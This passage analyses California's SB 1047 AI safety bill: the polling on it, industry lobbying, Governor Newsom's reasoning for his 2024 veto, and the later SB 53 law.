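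Forcing a choice hid how many people were unsure. It also reduced the bill's lead from 66 points to 60, because "reject it" gained eight points over the earlier opposition and "sign it" gained only two over the earlier support. In July, AIPI had also asked whether Newsom should sign, but had allowed "not sure". AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reports that 52 percent said he should sign, 14 percent said he should veto, and 34 percent did not know. Without those who did not know, the split is 79 to 21, almost exactly as in YouGov's poll. So "four in five want him to sign" and "about half want him to sign" may describe much the same state of opinion.

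YouGov asked about signing a second time, after telling respondents that the bill would also create a public computing center open to companies and academic researchers. Support for signing fell from 80 to 72 percent, and among Republicans from 71 to 59 percent, even though the sponsors considered the computing center one of the bill's attractions. Economic Security Project Action, one of the sponsors, reported the 80 percent figure but not the 72 percent figure in its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

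The figure became less precise as campaigners repeated it. *Help spread the word!*, a page on the supporters' campaign site that asked influencers to post videos, said "80% of Americans support this common-sense regulation". YouGov had interviewed registered voters, and 80 percent of them favored signing the bill when given no option to be undecided.

### AIPI's summer polls

AIPI's questions presented both sides' arguments. In July respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents expected red tape, an exodus of companies, and harm to small and open-source developers. Opponents could still have complained about the phrasing, since respondents also read that critics accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", a less persuasive criticism than bad drafting. The strategist who criticised the Chamber's poll thought AIPI's late-August question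 "much fairer".

Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian after the veto that support in the statewide polls had risen over time. AIPI's summer figures of 59, 65 and 70 percent fit that description, but the rise from July to early August is within the polls' margins of error. Opposition also rose between those two polls, from 20 to 25 percent, as fewer people said they were unsure, so the bill's lead only went from 39 points to 40.

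#### Technology workers

The July poll also offers evidence on whether the employees who signed the 9 September statement were typical of their industry. Among respondents who worked in technology, 64 percent supported the bill and 17 percent opposed it, compared with 58 and 20 percent of other respondents (AIPI, 2024). The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised the finding. When the Assembly passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that technology workers were even more likely than the general public to support it.

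The poll included too few technology workers to support that comparison. The results on signing imply that roughly one respondent in seven worked in technology, or about 140 of the 1,000 people polled. The margin of error was 5.2 points for the full sample and would be around 14 points for a group that small, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. But the 47-point lead among technology workers is too large to be chance, and it contradicts the claim that people in the industry generally rejected the bill. "Works in tech" is still a broad category that includes people at any kind of technology company, few of whom can have trained a large AI model.

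Technology workers were also more divided on how strict the bill was, and 49 percent of them thought it "just right", compared with 62 percent of other respondents. More of them found it too aggressive (19 percent versus 13), and more found it not aggressive enough (31 percent versus 25). The sample was small, so these differences are only suggestive.

#### Anthropic's proposed amendments

AIPI designed its poll of 4–5 August partly to test the changes that Anthropic had asked for in July. It described Anthropic as lobbying against the bill's passage, although the company had offered to support an amended version. On each change, most respondents preferred the bill as it stood:

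| Question | Keep the stricter version | Prefer the change |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce safety standards before any harm, or hold companies liable only after a catastrophe | 69% | 17% |
| Broad whistleblower protections that include contractors, or narrow ones for direct employees | 69% | 17% |
| Keep the Frontier Model Division, or remove it | 56% | 16% |
| Forbid companies to redact their published safety protocols, or allow it | 51% | 25% |

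Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill that technology companies had not yet changed. That is doubtful, because few voters can have had an opinion about redactions in safety protocols before a pollster asked, and people asked to choose between preventing a catastrophe and assigning blame after it tend to choose prevention. Ten days later Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the provisions for enforcement before harm occurs. In AIPI's September poll, 62 percent supported the amended bill, which is within sampling error of the 65 percent who had supported the stricter one, so voters either did not mind losing these provisions or had not noticed.

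### The poll that a critic helped to write

Lovely wrote that opponents dismissed the favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had run or commissioned them. AIPI responded by writing the next poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in an account based on anonymous supporters of the bill, called this an "adversarial collaboration", a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute design together.

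The opening question listed the bill's main provisions, including safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source developers, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sixty-two percent of respondents supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were in favour.

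Of the seven polls, this one is the best evidence of what Californians thought. A critic had approved the wording, it sampled likely voters in the state, and the interviews took place while the final bill awaited Newsom's decision. The 37-point lead is close to what AIPI had found when polling alone in July and early August, so AIPI's earlier wording probably did not produce the majority.

But support was less solid than the opening question suggests. When AIPI and Ball set out the opponents' case more fully, adding that laws should focus on present harms and that long-term risks were a national matter, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. In another question, they named supporters including Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Times, and critics including Nancy Pelosi, London Breed and many startups and investors. They also included a warning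 that vague language and extensive requirements could hurt startups, and the split narrowed to 48 to 33 percent.

Most of that last change came from Democrats. The share of Democrats siding with the supporters fell from 61 to 50 percent between the two questions, while the share of Republicans rose from 46 to 47 percent. Pelosi and Breed are prominent Democrats, and Musk was by then backing Donald Trump, so the names may have moved people more than the arguments did. Their effects can't be separated in this poll because the names and arguments changed at the same time.

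The first question reflected Ball's concern for open-source AI but left out the Chamber's warning about jobs, so a business group could reasonably say that nobody had yet put its case to voters. But the bill still led by 15 points in the least favourable of the three questions.

### State or federal rules

The Chamber and AIPI both asked who should regulate AI and got seemingly opposite results. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent said policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal level, and 25 percent said the state level. In the AIPI–Ball poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead, and 34 percent wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

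The two questions covered different situations. The Chamber asked which level of government was best in general, immediately after respondents had read about state bureaucrats fining startups. AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and included an argument for the alternative, that federal rules would avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. A person could prefer a federal law and still want California to act if there was none. Since Congress had passed no comparable law by September 2024, the AIPI–Ball question was closer to the choice Newsom faced. But it did not address how long a state should wait before concluding that Congress would not act, which was a large part of the two sides' disagreement.

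### How much voters cared

A later survey of 1,601 California adults broadly supports these results. Carnegie California (2025) found that majorities put safety ahead of innovation. Respondents also thought the government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. These requirements are close to the core of SB 1047, though it is easier to agree with a principle than to back a particular bill.

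These polls do not measure how much the issue mattered to people. In Binder's poll, 86 percent called AI safety rules an important priority for California, and 61 percent called them a very important one, but respondents did not have to weigh AI against housing, crime or the cost of living. AIPI itself described AI as "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

The AIPI–Ball results also did not show whether a veto would lose Newsom votes. When AIPI announced its late-August poll, it claimed that voters would blame him for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill, but that would hurt him politically only if the catastrophe happened. The closest thing to a direct test was a July question about state legislators. If their representative supported SB 1047, 38 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for that person and 16 percent more likely to vote against,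 while 47 percent said it would make no difference. People are poor at predicting what will change their votes, and voters who would reward a legislator for supporting a bill might not punish a governor for vetoing it.

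## Lobbying, Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce and the veto

### Lobbyists, donors and friends

Andreessen Horowitz, a $43 billion venture capital firm, led the public campaign against SB 1047. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that the firm had also hired Jason Kinney, a close adviser to Newsom, to lobby him for a veto. In 2020 Newsom had broken the state's COVID rules by attending Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant, and the scandal contributed to the attempt to recall him the next year. There is no public record of what Kinney told Newsom about the bill, so the hiring is evidence of little more than access.

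In public, the firm argued that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the dangerous purposes the bill listed. Garrison Lovely and a co-author pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the bill at that time required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm and one of the bill's most forceful critics, said in December that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation. As an investor, he said, "clearly I've got a bias" (Fortune, 2024).

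Y Combinator, an incubator that takes on about 500 startups a year, had never formally lobbied in California. It hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, according to The American Prospect. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, also organised founders, according to Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024). He asked startups to contact the Assembly's judiciary committee, and in late July invited every AI founder living in Wiener's district to an event in San Francisco. More than 100 came and criticised the bill. Lowe wrote up their complaints and circulated them in Sacramento. On 26 September, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote to Newsom at Lowe's urging to ask for a veto.

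Lowe told Bloomberg, "I like to think we had a big impact." Bloomberg noted that Newsom's reasons for the veto included concerns from the July event, such as the bill's lack of flexibility. Tan's letter probably changed little, because Newsom had publicly voiced several of his doubts nine days earlier. The founders' campaign may have mattered more. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate, said she had never seen startups join large companies in fighting a bill.

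Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who had previously supported both Newsom and Wiener, also had influence. White and Korte (2024), in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, named him among the wealthy investors who fought the bill. Astral Codex Ten said he donated $200,000 to Newsom's defence against the recall and helped rally other technology donors. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article, said Conway "reportedly lobbied hard" against SB 1047. The donation is better documented than the lobbying, for which neither Politico nor Transformer gave a named source. Conway's investments do not explain his position very well, since he owned stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which disagreed about the bill.

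More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to fight the recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. They included Conway, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Newsom also had personal ties to the industry. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding.

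Wiener had less success reaching the governor. He said in KQED's *California Blinks* that Newsom's office had not engaged with his own while the bill was moving through the Legislature. Wiener had met with Andreessen Horowitz, the large technology companies and several of the Stanford professors who opposed the bill.

### What Google's $10.7 million paid for

Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying California's government from July to September 2024, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. It had never spent more than $1.3 million in a quarter, CalMatters reported. The final votes on SB 1047 and Newsom's veto fell in those months, but the timing alone does not show that the spending led to the veto.

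Most of the money went to two groups that ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news. Google gave $7 million to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. That left about $950,000 for everything else. Google's filing lists more than 30 bills and does not divide the cost among them. Wiener thought the company had focused more on the journalism legislation. He told CalMatters that its lobbying on SB 1047 "was not a tidal wave of activity" and took place largely online.

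Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September. By then the Legislature had already voted on the bill and had been out of session for two weeks. Newsom was not among the recipients.

Other lobbying figures also include spending on issues besides SB 1047. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of the year, but that covered dozens of other policies. Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the third quarter, when it too opposed paying for news. These filings also would not show informal contact, such as a phone call to the governor from a friend.

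### Newsom's conversation with Marc Benioff

On 17 September Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him. Backstage, Newsom had listened to two AI leaders argue about SB 1047. He told the Los Angeles Times that he took advantage of such opportunities, and that the two had gone back and forth between "absolutely" and "absolutely not" on whether he should sign.

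On stage, Newsom signed three bills on deceptive AI content in elections, which he conceded was a bit of a "stunt", according to Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*. One required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, another banned people from knowingly spreading certain deceptive content close to an election, and the third required political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. Newsom said fake videos of Kamala Harris on Musk's network X had prompted him to act. He described these bills, and two on performers' likenesses that he had announced earlier that day, as "surgical".

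SB 1047 worried Newsom because it was broader. He spoke of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (Lazzaro, 2024, *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge*). He also wanted to protect the state's position in the industry, saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that" (Bloomberg, 2024, *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill*). He added that signing the wrong bills over a few years could seriously damage California's competitiveness.

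He then asked, "what are the demonstrable risks of AI and what are the hypothetical risks?" The question put SB 1047 at a disadvantage because the bill was meant to prevent disasters that had not yet happened, while voters had already seen deepfakes. But narrow laws on visible harms had problems too. According to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, a federal judge soon blocked one of the election deepfake laws.

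Newsom did not sound entirely opposed. He said he felt a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which even the technology's strongest promoters shared, and called this "a difficult place to land". ABC News reported in *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* that he also said California had to lead on regulation because the federal government had not acted. He said of the possible chilling effect, "I'm processing that."

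Newsom told Benioff that he had 38 AI bills left to decide. Unlike the others, he said, SB 1047 had "created its own weather system". He was not sure that many people had read it, but "a lot of people have feelings about it". In an interview with the Los Angeles Times that month, he called it one of those rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

That remark was probably an exaggerated way of saying that both sides had made persuasive arguments, because much of what he said at Dreamforce reappeared in his reasons for the veto. He is less likely to have meant literally that a well-timed phone call could have settled the matter. But the remark does suggest that he was open to persuasion by people who could get him on the phone, which most of the 7,000 people who signed the supporters' petition could not. He also could not avoid the decision by waiting because, as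 Lazzaro explained, a bill he neither signed nor vetoed by 30 September would become law.

### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom (2024) gave his reasons for the veto in a message to the Senate on 29 September. He began by writing that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then pointed to the bills he had signed on risks such as deepfakes and threats to privacy.

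Newsom wrote that the main question was whether a law should select AI models by the cost and computing power of their training, as SB 1047 did, or by the risks they posed. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law that covered only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security".

He also thought size was a poor guide to which large systems needed strict rules. The bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

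Newsom therefore objected that the bill covered both too little and too much. These objections are consistent if the law should regulate how AI is used rather than the models themselves. Under such a law, a small model that diagnoses patients might need closer supervision than a huge one that drafts emails.

This approach is harder to apply to the disasters that SB 1047 addressed. Astral Codex Ten objected that terrorists who adapt a company's model to build a weapon will not obey California's rules on how to use it. The developer is in a better position to prevent this, because it can act before the model reaches them. Newsom was right that a cheap, specialised model might be dangerous, but that is a reason to regulate such models too and does little to justify leaving the largest ones unregulated. His point about basic functions was also weak, because the bill's safety duties concerned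 critical harms and did not set standards for ordinary tasks like drafting emails.

Newsom made a stronger argument when he wrote that "Adaptability is critical", since any fixed threshold can become outdated. The bill would have let the state change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million minimum, so cheaper models would have remained outside the law however dangerous they became.

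Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe, enforceable consequences. He rejected OpenAI's argument that national security risks should be left to the federal government. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. But he wanted any such law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

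This demand for evidence followed from his distinction at Dreamforce between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, and he was still concerned about innovation and California's lead. But he no longer mentioned open-source developers, and his argument about the danger from smaller models does not appear in press accounts of his conversation with Benioff. At Dreamforce he had worried that the bill would do too much, and twelve days later he also argued that it would do too little. He may have thought about the bill more carefully by then. The new argument was also convenient, because it let him tell people who wanted AI regulated that he wanted something better.

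### Competing explanations

Newsom's record gives some reason to think his objections were sincere. He had twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, the second time just before he vetoed SB 1047. His 2013 book, *Citizenville*, urged governments to adopt new technology faster. He also went against technology companies in 2024 by signing limits on "addictive feeds" for children, which trade groups representing Meta, Google and others had opposed.

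The truck bill also gives some reason to doubt that Newsom saw the computing threshold as SB 1047's central flaw. He said he had offered amendments to the truck bill that its backers had not accepted, while Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged on SB 1047. The threshold had been in SB 1047 since Wiener introduced it in February, so Newsom had months to ask for a different test. Governors often stay out of debates over pending bills, but by his own account Newsom had not done so with the truck bill.

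Another possible explanation is the state's economy, which Newsom came close to citing when he spoke of California's dominance. Income tax from wealthy technology workers and investors had helped to swing the state budget from a large surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was "unlikely to sign a bill with that much organized local opposition", especially from the industry behind those swings. She called him "actually quite risk-averse".

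Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the technical claims may have thought a veto was safer. This would explain the veto even if the industry's warnings were wrong, because Newsom only had to fear they might be right. Kousser's explanation is also compatible with a sincere objection, since a governor can believe he should protect a major source of jobs and tax revenue.

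Critics often explained the veto less generously, saying that Newsom wanted to be president and feared losing technology donors. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering such donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a presidential run in the next four to eight years. Conway, Tan and Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, all praised Newsom after the veto, but they would have been just as pleased if he had vetoed the bill for other reasons.

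The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Harris was the Democratic nominee in September 2024, and KQED noted that Newsom's ambitions were presumably on hold. Some of his Hollywood donors had also asked him to sign, so either decision would disappoint some of his supporters. A Newsom spokesperson, Bob Salladay, told White and Korte that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry".

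Some thought Pelosi had influenced the decision. She was close to Newsom, and she praised him on X less than an hour after the veto. If she did influence him, their relationship probably mattered more than her allies' arguments, because Newsom rejected the view of Lofgren and others that states should leave the issue to Congress. White and Korte described Pelosi's opposition as a blow to Wiener but did not report any conversation in which she asked Newsom for a veto.

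### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom promised to keep working on the problem. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Newsom also ordered state agencies to expand their study of how AI could threaten critical infrastructure, starting with water systems and then communications.

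Li's appointment angered the bill's supporters. She had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI startup. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, told White and Korte that it was "ironic" to give the job to outspoken opponents of the bill and that she doubted anything meaningful would come of it. Li replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the experts who were building AI, including those in universities and startups.

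Olle's doubts proved too pessimistic. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the group's report on 17 June 2025. The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of serious incidents. Wiener used these ideas in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener had told White and Korte in 2024 that if the defeat of SB 1047 led to "actual, tangible policy", it would be "a win in the long run".

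According to Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025), SB 53 requires some developers to publish their safety and security protocols, creates a way to report major safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and lays the groundwork for CalCompute. Wiener left out the most contested parts of SB 1047. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to hire an outside auditor every year, and it does not impose a general duty of reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, backed SB 53. The major AI companies that had opposed SB 1047 did not publicly oppose SB 53.

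The new law makes it hard to argue that Newsom would never regulate the largest AI models, or that he appointed the working group only to make the issue go away. But it casts doubt on his main argument for the veto. SB 53 covers models based on the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. It applies regardless of whether a model will be used in a high-risk setting, and it leaves out the smaller models Newsom had warned about.

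Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds after the working group studied the question, or the issue may never have been decisive for him. He had also demanded severe consequences for bad actors, yet he signed a law with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, far below what SB 1047 would have allowed.

The industry's change of position is consistent with the view that its opposition kept Newsom from signing SB 1047 in 2024, whether he was worried about tax revenue or donors. But SB 53 required much less of the companies. That gave them less to object to, and it could also have led a governor who honestly thought SB 1047 too burdensome to sign SB 53.
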